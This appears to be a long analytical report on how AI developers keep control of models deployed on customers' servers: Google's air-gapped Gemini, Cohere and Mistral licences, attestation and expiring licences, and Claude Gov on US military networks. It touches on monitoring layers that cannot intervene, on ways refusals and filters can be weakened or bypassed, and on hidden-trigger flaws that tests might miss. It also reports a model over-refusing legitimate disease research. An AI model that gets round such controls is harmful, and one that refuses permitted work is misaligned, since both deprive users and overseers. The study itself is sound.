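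Google issues patches for the platform as numbered releases and hotfixes. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.1 hotfixes* lists 15 hotfixes for a single release. Hotfix 2 repaired security faults in containerd, a program that runs other software in isolated packages. It also let Google's translation tool, which could previously translate only into English or German, translate between any of its languages. A customer that installed the hotfix for the security fixes would also have changed how one of its AI tools worked. Other hotfixes rewrote runbooks, the step-by-step instructions for operators, so even where a partner runs the site, its staff work partly from procedures that Google wrote.

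Google does not explain in its hotfix list how the files cross the air gap or who approves them. In Luxembourg, Telindus installs the updates. On a classified network, the customer's security office would probably have to approve them first.

Patches can also be old before they reach the customer. On 20 February 2026 Google Cloud (2026) released version 1.14.12 with an operating-system image numbered 20251217. If that number is a date, as it appears to be, the image was 65 days old on release. If a site then took 30 days to approve and install it, a flaw fixed just after 17 December would still be open there about three months later, and closing it would require another release.

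It is also unclear which filters run in the air-gapped version. Any check that depends on Google's servers, as the connected version's recitation check appears to, would have to run locally or not at all. Google does not say which in its general descriptions of the air-gapped product, nor who on site may change a filter's threshold.

Google also does not explain what happens when a licence ends. It could build an expiry date into the software, which would work without a connection, but it mentions none in these descriptions. Without one, it would have to rely on its contract or ask the partner running the site to shut Gemini down. Under an export order like the one in June 2026, Google could presumably stop every connected server outside the United States within an hour. But if the Singaporean agencies do run air-gapped copies, it might have to ask them to switch Gemini off and take their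 word that they had.

### Protecting the weights

Because the weights are in the customer's building, Google has to stop the site's administrators from extracting them. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect both the weights and the customer's prompts while they are in use. SiliconANGLE's launch report says the protection also covers the graphics processors, which do most of the model's calculations.

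The hardware rules support this design. Google runs the connected service only on the configuration it has certified, and it requires each server's identification number before installation. It also asks for the data drives' security codes, which usually let someone erase and reset a locked drive, but it does not state why it wants them. The parts list includes a Dell service plan, "Keep Your Hard Drive", under which the customer keeps failed drives instead of returning them. This keeps the customer's data in the building, along with any encrypted remains of the weights on those drives.

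The installation, architecture and monitoring pages for the connected version do not cite any outside test in which someone with physical access tried to extract the weights. The evidence that the weights are protected is therefore Google's description of the design.

The air-gapped version cannot use this design unchanged, because Google's servers cannot check a machine they cannot reach. Google gets some protection by supplying the hardware and, at some sites, by having its own or a partner's staff run it. Google's general descriptions of the product mention neither a local replacement for the remote check nor any other technical protection for the weights.

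### How far the on-site models lag

According to ITdaily, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in its public cloud before its April 2025 conference, where it announced 2.5 Flash. Gemini became generally available to customers with air-gapped sites on 27 August. For 2.5 Pro, that was a lag of at least 140 days, counting from the day Google announced the on-site service.

The connected version later fell further behind Google's public cloud, which by March 2026 offered Gemini 3 Flash and 3 Pro in preview. In June the architecture page for the connected version still listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had announced 14 months earlier. The listed variant was "128k", apparently a limit of 128,000 tokens at a time, though Shirodkar had advertised Gemini's ability to analyse a million. By August Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among its public models.

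Google's marketing implied a much shorter lag. Sambi wrote on 22 April 2026 that the "latest Gemini Flash models" were available in preview to connected customers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, and that Google already supported air-gapped customers. He gave no version numbers. In June the architecture page still listed servers with the older H200 processors as a requirement. Google may have been slow to update the page, or it may have offered the newer models only to selected customers.

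The air-gapped version's lag after August 2025 is harder to measure. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only two models for it, both embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, even though Google had been selling Gemini on the air-gapped version for about ten months.

The lag may suit customers that want a stable version to test, but an older model lacks any later improvements Google made to safety training, and people have had longer to find prompts that get past its refusals.

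### Cirrascale

A customer can also use Google Distributed Cloud without running a data centre. On 22 April 2026 Cirrascale (2026), a San Diego company that rents out AI computing power, announced that it would run Gemini for governments and businesses in its own data centres, either connected or air-gapped. Cirrascale provides the hardware, tunes its performance and supports the customer. According to a report on longform.social, Cirrascale installs both Google Distributed Cloud and Gemini on a Dell server. In Google's instructions for the connected version, a Google technician does the installation.

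Cirrascale promises that data "never leaves your infrastructure", but also says Gemini runs inside Cirrascale's infrastructure. Both statements are true only if "your infrastructure" includes machines in Cirrascale's building. A hospital that chose this service to avoid sending records to Google would still be sending them to another company, and would have to find out whether Cirrascale's staff could read them.

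The arrangement also makes it less clear who should notice and stop misuse. A connected server sends usage figures to a project in Google's public cloud. Cirrascale does not say in its announcement whether that project belongs to it or to the customer. If it belongs to Cirrascale, Google might see the total traffic without knowing which organisation produced it. On an air-gapped server, Cirrascale's staff would be best placed to install a patch or turn the model off. Google would depend on its contract with Cirrascale, as O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to do with partners that hold their weights.

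Cirrascale advertised a "production-ready" Gemini service in April 2026, but in July Google still barred production use of the connected preview. Cirrascale may have separate terms, or its production customers may use the air-gapped version. Cirrascale also sells Gemini as fully air-gapped on Dell hardware, but the Dell server that Google documents for the connected version shuts its models down after 30 minutes offline. An air-gapped service would need a different way to check the software, and Cirrascale's announcement does not describe one.

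## Licensed weights on customers' servers, and the means of protecting them

Google's connected version of Gemini stops working half an hour after it loses its connection to Google. Other developers sell models that can run without contact with the seller. Cohere, a Canadian developer, offers its Command language models this way, and its *Private deployments* states that the company has "zero access to the data you process". Mistral AI, a French developer, makes a similar appeal to customers who do not want to depend on a foreign cloud.

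Once the weights are on a customer's server, the seller can protect them with a contract or with hardware that won't run the model without the seller's permission. As far as their published documents show, Cohere and Mistral rely mostly on contracts.

### What a Cohere customer receives

Cohere's *Private Deployment* says that a new customer gets a licence key and a list of containers to download. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. The customer supplies the servers, either its own or rented from a cloud company. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says the model can run on a fully isolated network.

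Cohere's customers use a key as both username and password for the site where they download its model containers. *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, Cohere's guide, explains that they can then copy the containers anywhere, including onto an air-gapped network. Its sample commands for starting a model include the container's name and the number of graphics processors (GPUs), but no key. The guide doesn't state whether the running software checks for a valid licence. The commands suggest that it doesn't, in which case cancelling a key would prevent further downloads but leave existing copies working. The instructions also don't mention encrypting the weights.

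Cohere's contract restricts customers much more than its software appears to. Its published standard licence for customers who buy through a resale partner, last updated on 20 July 2026, is revocable and binds the customer to Cohere's usage policy, which Cohere can change. Customers may not resell the model, use it to build a competitor, or run it from any of seven countries, including China and Russia. Cohere can add a country to the list by telling the customer. It can also suspend access if it reasonably decides that the use may break export law, though on an isolated server it would have to ask the customer to stop using the model.

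It is unclear whether Cohere lets customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own data. The licence forbids customers to modify the products, and its definition of modifying includes customisation and adaptation. But Cohere's overview advertises private fine-tuning as a benefit, and the container includes software for it. The licence also says that Cohere's protection against copyright claims does not cover claims that result from fine-tuning, an exception that would be unnecessary if no customer could fine-tune. Cohere or its partner probably grants permission in individual contracts. The question also matters for safety, because further training can weaken the model's refusals.

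Although Cohere promises zero access, its standard licence gives it the right to access, store and disclose a customer's prompts to provide the product and check compliance. Cohere has no route to an air-gapped server, so the right has little practical effect there. It could matter when a customer sends a sample of its data for technical support or when an auditor visits.

### Mistral's proprietary models

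Mistral AI publishes the weights of many of its models and labels its proprietary ones "Premier." These include OCR 4.1, which reads documents, and Codestral, which completes code. In May 2025, Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that customers could already host Mistral Medium 3, a proprietary model, on their own machines with four or more GPUs.

It is less clear which proprietary models customers can host now. Mistral AI's *Deployment* lists only cloud companies and Mistral's own computing service as ways to access its commercial models. But Mistral issued new terms for deployment on customers' own servers in March and May 2026, so it presumably still sells such deployments by individual agreement.

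Those terms no longer cover Mistral's flagship, Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters whose weights the company published on 29 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that anyone may use it free of charge unless they sell model hosting. Mistral can no longer revoke that model by technical means. The restrictions below apply to the models it keeps private.

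Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), customers who hold weights must protect them at least as well as their own similarly sensitive secrets and report any leak immediately. The terms generally cap Mistral's liability, but set no cap on either side's liability for breaching the licence or confidentiality. Mistral also marks each customer's copy, for example with a watermark, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. The mark could help once someone finds the model on a public website, but it doesn't let Mistral see or use the copy, so Mistral can't use it to detect a former customer still running the model on its own servers.

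Mistral allows more customisation than Cohere's standard licence does. Customers own what they develop under Mistral's terms, but not the underlying model. When the agreement ends, they must destroy the original models and any customised versions, including those fine-tuned on their own files.

The customer's agreement ends automatically if Mistral's contract with the reseller ends, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Mistral promises at least six months' notice before discontinuing a product, but the reseller clause has no notice period of its own.

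Mistral sets much looser limits on how these customers use its models. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans content related to weapons development and warfare, among other things, on Mistral's own service, but expressly excludes products on customers' or partners' machines. Newer terms apply the policy to audio models wherever they run. For other models on those machines, customers must obey the law and the licence, but they may switch off the output filters Mistral supplies if they take responsibility for the results. Cohere applies its usage policy wherever its model runs, though it is no better able than Mistral to detect a breach on an isolated server.

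Mistral's partner terms also forbid customers to bypass moderation mechanisms or to perform "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". A bank's security team would therefore need permission before checking how easily an employee could get past the filters. The rule protects Mistral's secrets but discourages the people best placed to test the model in its real setting.

For models that European law treats as posing a systemic risk, Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) also allow the company to withdraw a model if the risk becomes unacceptable, and require customers to report serious incidents to it within 48 hours. On an isolated site, Mistral would depend on the customer to switch off the model or send the report.

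### Reports and audits

The two companies check compliance mainly through reports and inspections. Mistral AI (2026) has separate terms for customers who buy directly and run the model on their own machines.

| | Cohere, through a reseller | Mistral, through a reseller | Mistral, bought directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reports | Yes, on Cohere's form | Not mentioned | Every quarter, if the licence caps usage |
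| Notice before an audit | 10 days | 30 business days | 10 business days |
| Limit on audits | None stated | One a year | One a year |
| Audits after the licence ends | For one year | For one year | For one year |
| Deletion after the licence ends | Within 5 days, with a certificate if Cohere asks | Within 7 days, with a certificate | Not in these terms |

The reports are for billing. Mistral's customers count seats, pages or servers, and Cohere promises not to ask for confidential information from prompts or answers on its form. Like the usage figures from Google's connected servers, the reports show how much a customer uses a model but not what the customer uses it for.

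Audits could find more, since Mistral's auditors may enter the premises and inspect computer systems, but they may arrive too late because Mistral must give 30 business days' notice. If a reseller's customer loses its licence on 1 June, it must destroy its copies by 8 June, but an audit announced on 1 June would not begin until mid-July. A customer that kept a copy would have six weeks to move it off its servers. The auditor can confirm that the model is gone from the servers but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. On a classified site, the auditor would presumably also need a security clearance, which neither company's terms address.

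The contracts still offer some protection. A large company with its own auditors and lawyers who read deletion clauses has little reason to risk a lawsuit over an old model. Contracts are weakest against thieves, who are not party to them, and against customers outside the reach of the seller's courts.

### Keeping technical control of a copy

A developer that wants more protection than a customer's promise can try to make the customer's copy of the weights unusable without the developer's permission. The usual design has several parts, each of which depends on the ones before it.

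The developer encrypts the weights before shipping them. Anyone who copies the file without the key gets useless data. But current processors can't run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere while the model runs.

Confidential computing, which Google uses on its connected servers, tries to limit the exposure of decrypted weights to one program's memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The GPUs need the same protection, and the main processor and the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other, which slows the traffic between them. The slowdown should be modest for inference, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory and relatively little text crosses the link. It is larger when the model first loads, or when a model is too big for one GPU and the GPUs must constantly exchange results.

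The developer then has to make sure that only its approved software receives the key. This is the job of attestation, which usually works as follows:

1. The developer's key server sends the customer's machine a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one byte of the software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key tied to its manufacturer.
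4. The key server checks that the signature is genuine, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights key so that only this protected program can open it.

The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report after changing the software. The fingerprint can also protect the safety stack. If the approved software includes a classifier and a logging program, removing either one changes the fingerprint, and the administrator gets no key. This would prevent a customer from switching off filters, which Mistral's terms allow. However, attestation doesn't show the developer whether the approved software has a bug or what people are asking the model.

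An expiry date lets the developer revoke access. The developer signs a licence that is valid until a certain day, and the approved software erases the key and the readable weights on that day unless it has received a new licence. An administrator can't simply delete the check, because that would change the software's fingerprint.

The software can also enforce usage limits by counting tokens and refusing requests above an agreed total. Cohere currently handles limits for its workplace system North through billing. A customer that has licensed a certain number of tokens per minute and exceeds it even once owes an extra fee for the rest of the term. An enforced limit would stop or slow the model at that moment. This would contain a stolen copy better than a fee could, but it would also interrupt legitimate users when demand is highest.

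### A 90-day licence on an air-gapped site

A server on an air-gapped site can't request a key from the developer over a network, but a courier could carry the attestation report out and the encrypted key back. If each trip through the customer's security office takes 12 days, the model would be unavailable for 24 days after every restart, including one caused by a power cut.

A more practical design puts a hardware security module, a small key-holding device, on the site. It stores the weights key, checks the attestation report, and releases the key while it has a valid licence. The developer has to trust a device it can no longer reach, but the servers can restart without outside help.

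Suppose the developer signs a 90-day licence on 1 March and the file takes 12 days to pass the security office. The licence expires on 30 May, so the model starts on 13 March with 78 days left. If a renewal takes 30 days from request to installation, the customer has to ask for it by 30 April.

The renewal can be a very small file containing a new date, the device's identification number and the developer's signature. Security staff can inspect it easily, and nothing secret has to leave the site. If the developer wants a usage report before it signs, someone has to approve the report's release, and the 30 days may no longer be enough.

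A careful customer would ask for overlapping licences. If the developer signs a new 90-day licence every 45 days and delivery takes 12 days, each new licence arrives when the old one still has 33 days left. That leaves time for a second delivery if a file is corrupted or a disk is lost. The overlap also delays revocation. When the developer decides to end the customer's access, the newest licence it has signed still has between 45 and 90 days to run, or about 67 on average. That is a very long delay if the customer is actively misusing the model.

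#### Stopping the clock from being changed

The expiry date is useful only if the system has the correct date, and the customer's administrator controls the server's ordinary clock. If the software relied on that clock, the administrator could keep the licence from expiring by setting the clock back to 13 March each evening.

The software could use a timer inside the processor that the administrator can't adjust. Such a timer typically resets when the machine restarts, so the software also has to save the latest time it has read and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. The administrator could then restore an old copy of the disk that holds an earlier time. To detect this, the key device can keep a counter that only goes up. The software saves the counter's current value with the time, so the value on an old copy won't match the counter.

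The licence period must also include the hours when the machine is off. If the system counted only running time, a site that ran the model for eight hours a day could stretch a 90-day licence over 270 days. The key device therefore needs its own battery-powered clock, which only a command signed by the developer can reset. A clock error of 20 parts per million would amount to less than three minutes over 90 days, which is harmless. The device must also stop working if the battery dies, or the customer could remove the battery to stop the clock.

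A token limit needs no clock, though it still needs the counter. A site that sends 20,000 requests a day, at 3,000 tokens each, uses 60 million tokens a day and 5.4 billion in 90 days. If an emergency doubled its workload, the site would use up an allowance of 5.4 billion tokens in 45 days, so the licence would run out soonest when the customer most needed the model.

#### Expiry in the middle of critical work

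Suppose the licence expires on 30 May while engineers at an isolated power-grid control centre are using the model to trace a fault. Under the strictest design, the software erases the weights from memory, the next request fails, and the model's place in any long task is lost. The engineers can phone the developer, which may be willing to help but has no connection to the system. A new licence file has to pass the security office, which normally takes 12 days.

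A developer can make licence expiry less abrupt. The system might warn administrators from day 45, let running tasks finish, and then refuse new users before it cuts off existing ones. The customer could also keep a sealed emergency code that extends the licence once, by 30 days, and the device would record its use for the developer to see at the next renewal. Every such concession also gives a dishonest customer more time with the model. If a licence has 90 days left when the developer decides to cut a customer off, the emergency code could let that customer keep using the model for about four months.

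Even a generous design can fail because of a faulty clock or an administrator who ignores the warnings. If losing the model would endanger people, the centre needs another model on the same network that does not depend on the same licence, or staff who can do the work without a model.

### Physical access

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this kind of hardware protection. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors, replied that they had not designed the products to withstand such attacks.

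That is a reasonable answer for a public cloud, where guards and locked cages keep customers away from the hardware. It is less useful to a developer whose weights are in the customer's own building, where the person the developer most needs to keep out may own the server, employ the guards and have months to work undisturbed.

The protection still makes theft harder. An ordinary administrator can copy an unprotected container with one command, whereas a physical attack takes expertise, equipment and a decision by someone at the site to break the contract. This should be enough to deter most companies, but a foreign intelligence service could meet all three conditions. It would need to succeed only once, since a readable copy of the weights does not expire and runs on any suitable machine.

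A developer worried about such an attacker has to add protections that don't depend on the chip. It could supply sealed racks, station its own staff at the site, or refuse to ship its most capable models there. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted customers even though those customers didn't control the machines it ran on, so it seems unlikely that it would give an ordinary customer the weights with only confidential computing to protect them.

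### Whether an expiring licence is a kill switch

Customers have good reason to dislike expiring licences. Many buy a private copy so that no outsider can stop their work, and an expiring licence lets the developer do so. The developer might refuse to renew during a dispute over the price or the usage policy. It might also go bankrupt, or its government might forbid it to renew. The Pentagon has a similar fear about the influence developers retain over its systems.

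The term "kill switch" is misleading for an air-gapped site, because the developer can't choose when to shut the model off. If it refuses to renew the license, the refusal takes effect on an expiry date that both sides have known for weeks. Expiry is therefore a poor way to interrupt a particular operation, and the customer has time to find a replacement or go to court.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and Bedrock customers lost the model at once. A site that renewed a 90-day licence only once per period would have had a one-in-five chance of its renewal date falling within the suspension. A site that renewed the same licence every 45 days would have kept the model, because a renewal delayed by 18 days would still have arrived before the old licence expired. In a six-month dispute, both sites would have lost the model.

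Expiry gives the developer little power in a short dispute and nearly complete power in a long one. Customers can limit this power with a contract that requires the developer to renew unless a court or an agreed arbitrator permits it to stop. The contract could also require the developer to deposit the means of renewal with an independent firm, which would take over if the developer went bankrupt. A government order could still override both arrangements if the firm were under the same government's authority. A foreign ministry would therefore want the firm to be in its own country, but that is the arrangement an export-control office would be most likely to forbid.

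Cohere's licence lets it build in "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use", which could include an expiry check. A customer that wants to rule this out should do so before signing, and ask what a running container does when its key lapses.

The case for expiry depends a good deal on what the model can do. If a former customer keeps a document reader for an extra year, Mistral loses some revenue. But if a model can plan and carry out intrusions, a malicious user with a permanent copy could do damage that no later lawsuit would repair, so its developer has a strong reason to insist on an end date.

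Customers that will not accept the protections on licensed weights can use published weights instead. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* presents Large 4 as a way for organisations to "own, customize, and control their AI". These customers give up some quality. In blind comparisons of coding answers reported by Mistral, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests in three public sets of test prompts, but that figure applies only to the weights as published, and anyone who downloads them can retrain them.

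## Claude on classified American networks

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic's models on American military networks have no expiring licence. That record is unusually detailed because Anthropic and the US government went to court over what the company could do to its model after delivery. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, moved to exclude Anthropic as a security risk, partly on the grounds that the company might disable its model during a war. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

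American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic said the agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Anthropic wrote in its court complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems.

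The Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude for Impact Levels (IL) 4 and 5, two of the Pentagon's grades for cloud systems, which are based on how sensitive the data is. IL4 and IL5 cover controlled but unclassified work, while IL6 and IL7 are the classified levels.

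### What Anthropic delivers

Most of what is publicly known about the arrangement comes from a court declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, made under penalty of perjury. He said that Anthropic hands the model to the Department or one of its main contractors, and that others run it.

One platform that used Claude is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries a BBC report, calls Maven the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to look through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed the data and helped to identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Anthropic could not see the prompts, and it could not reach, alter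 or shut down the copy of Claude that answered them.

A deployed copy's weights stay as they were on delivery, whatever users type. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in his memo justifying Anthropic's exclusion that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy answered that a deployed model cannot change or degrade on its own. Its answers could still change if an operator rewrote the system prompt or connected the model to different tools, but Anthropic would not make those decisions.

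To update Claude, Anthropic also has to train a new model that replaces the old one, because it cannot patch a model like ordinary software. The cloud companies and the Department test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of baseline models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests. The Department decides whether and when to deploy the new model.

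The Department therefore gets a stable version, which the customers in Facchini's audit lacked, but any fault in it remains until Anthropic trains a replacement and the Department approves it.

The tests also cover only the prompts that the testers think of, so they could miss a hidden flaw triggered by one unusual phrase. The government eventually made a similar argument, that Anthropic might make a hard-to-detect change to a future Claude. It offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change, and Lin noted that the government controls when any new model is installed. In September a federal appeals court gave more weight to Anthropic's power to train and update the model when it upheld a separate exclusion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

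### The safeguards on Claude Gov

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Claude Gov has weaker versions of the two that work outside the weights.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow its principles and refuse some tasks | Also part of the weights, in models tailored to national security users |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
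| Usage policy | Anthropic can look for breaches and close accounts | Fewer restrictions, binding only by contract |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He added that Anthropic also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

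These trained limits can hinder legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using it instead of Claude Gov. A model trained for the public can refuse disease research prompts because they resemble weapons research. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its mission. Lin found no evidence that the CDC considered the limits malicious or was unhappy with the fix.

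Pentagon officials disliked such refusals because they could not predict them. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official complained that it was unworkable for Claude to block some applications unexpectedly.

The monitoring layer on Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts but cannot block a prompt or change the model's behaviour. If the operator's staff read the scores, they could notice a user who repeatedly made suspicious requests. Anthropic never sees the scores, so it could not have used them to spot the 2025 espionage campaign. OpenAI has agreed a different design with the Department, including a "safety layer" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

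The usage policy is also looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Department's platform partners agreed to the policy, so Anthropic relied partly on contractors for assurance that these limits would be respected.

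Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. A request to pick out the vehicles in a drone image looks the same whether an officer or an automatic weapon will act on the reply. In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" while they were discussing a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop these two, which led to the dispute.

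### How well supported the account is

Ramasamy is the source for the statements about the partner platforms, the safeguard that scores prompts, the static weights, the testing before deployment, and Anthropic's inability to see prompts or enforce its policy. A separate declaration by Anthropic's chief science officer supports the claim that the policy always banned the two disputed uses.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which benefits if the court believes him. In an earlier filing, on 20 March, he wrote that "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working," as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Lin did not commission an independent engineer to check this. She ruled by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter.

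The government did not contradict him, though it was in a good position to do so because its own staff and contractors ran the systems. Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, but neither the memo nor the rest of the administrative record identified a technical means of doing so. The Department also audited its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any. By the time of the summary judgment, its lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could affect a running model. They dropped the same claim in the appeals court case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

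The government had strong reason to produce a counterexample, so its silence is better evidence than the declaration alone. But it supports a fairly narrow conclusion, because Ramasamy described Anthropic's own access. An operator such as Palantir can presumably stop or replace the model on a platform it runs. Officers who worry that a company could switch off an AI system during an operation would have to consider whether the operator could do so too.

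### How Anthropic learns about a military use

Anthropic has no prompts, risk scores or access to the machines, so it depends on people to tell it how the military uses Claude. Some of this information is routine feedback from government customers on the model's performance, which Ramasamy said was always positive outside the contract dispute. The company also heard about the CDC's trouble with refusals. Anthropic mostly learns from such reports whether the model works, because customers have little reason to report a use that breaks the terms.

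The only known time Anthropic asked about a specific operation became part of the government's case against it. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented on Claude's use in an operation to a company that supplies the Department with operational support software. Michael described this as questioning whether the use was proper. In his memo, he said that the executive made the comment during active military operations and that the contract clearly permitted the use.

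Judge Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the job's legality or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei also told the Department, before it excluded Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use.

Lin did not name the operation the executive asked about. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, but it is unclear whether this was the same operation.

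The executive evidently knew or suspected something about the operation. But a contractor might not be allowed to answer such a question, and Anthropic would have no log to check the answer against. Asking also turned out to be risky. If a developer's question to a contractor can later appear in a memo as a sign of hostility, its staff will probably ask fewer questions, and asking was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn about misuse.

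The two sides had discussed a more formal channel. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic would have learned of a sensitive use in advance from such a call, but only if the Department chose to make it. If an officer had gone ahead without asking, the model would not have enforced the prohibition.

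### Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, despite his threat to exclude the company or to use the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September.

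The government was therefore removing Anthropic as a supplier while ordering it not to leave early. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move, and in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) it accepted that the Department may choose its own contractors. Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no way to remove the model, so the Department and its contractors had to do it.

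Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared federal AI service. The Treasury removed them from its systems within about a week. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. An agency that reaches a model through a website or a shared service can cut off access in this way, though its staff must then find another model or do without.

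The Pentagon had a harder job because Claude was part of working systems and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, estimated that the military would need over a month just to begin moving its Iran operations off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps officer told Janes that his service would not use Claude in Maven.

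On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the February orders and the exclusion that followed. Her ruling left the Department free to stop using Claude and change suppliers. A second exclusion, under another law, stayed in force. By 8 June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

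On 10 September, nine days after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 30 September date is therefore Michael's forecast, and it was later than both the six-month limit and the chief information officer's deadline.

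In October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said it had still been using Claude the week before, for research, analysis, intelligence collection and operations against Iran. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement from a spokesperson. The withdrawal took seven to eight months.

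Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about when Claude left Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated with Maven that it would have been hard to remove quickly. This is difficult to reconcile with Michael's claim that the platform had moved months earlier. Michael was defending the exclusion in court and had reason to make the move sound easy. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, but they were anonymous. The two accounts would conflict less if the last 10 per cent of the work included intelligence systems outside Maven.

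Much of the delay came from finding replacements, which had to be tested on the classified systems and made to work with the platforms built around Claude. Michael conceded at the same September briefing that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Department could presumably have told its operators to stop using Claude immediately if it had been willing to lose the tool during a war. An official had told Axios in February that the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement" before ending the relationship.

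The withdrawal may still be incomplete. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," and also excluded supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the statement that all use had ceased.

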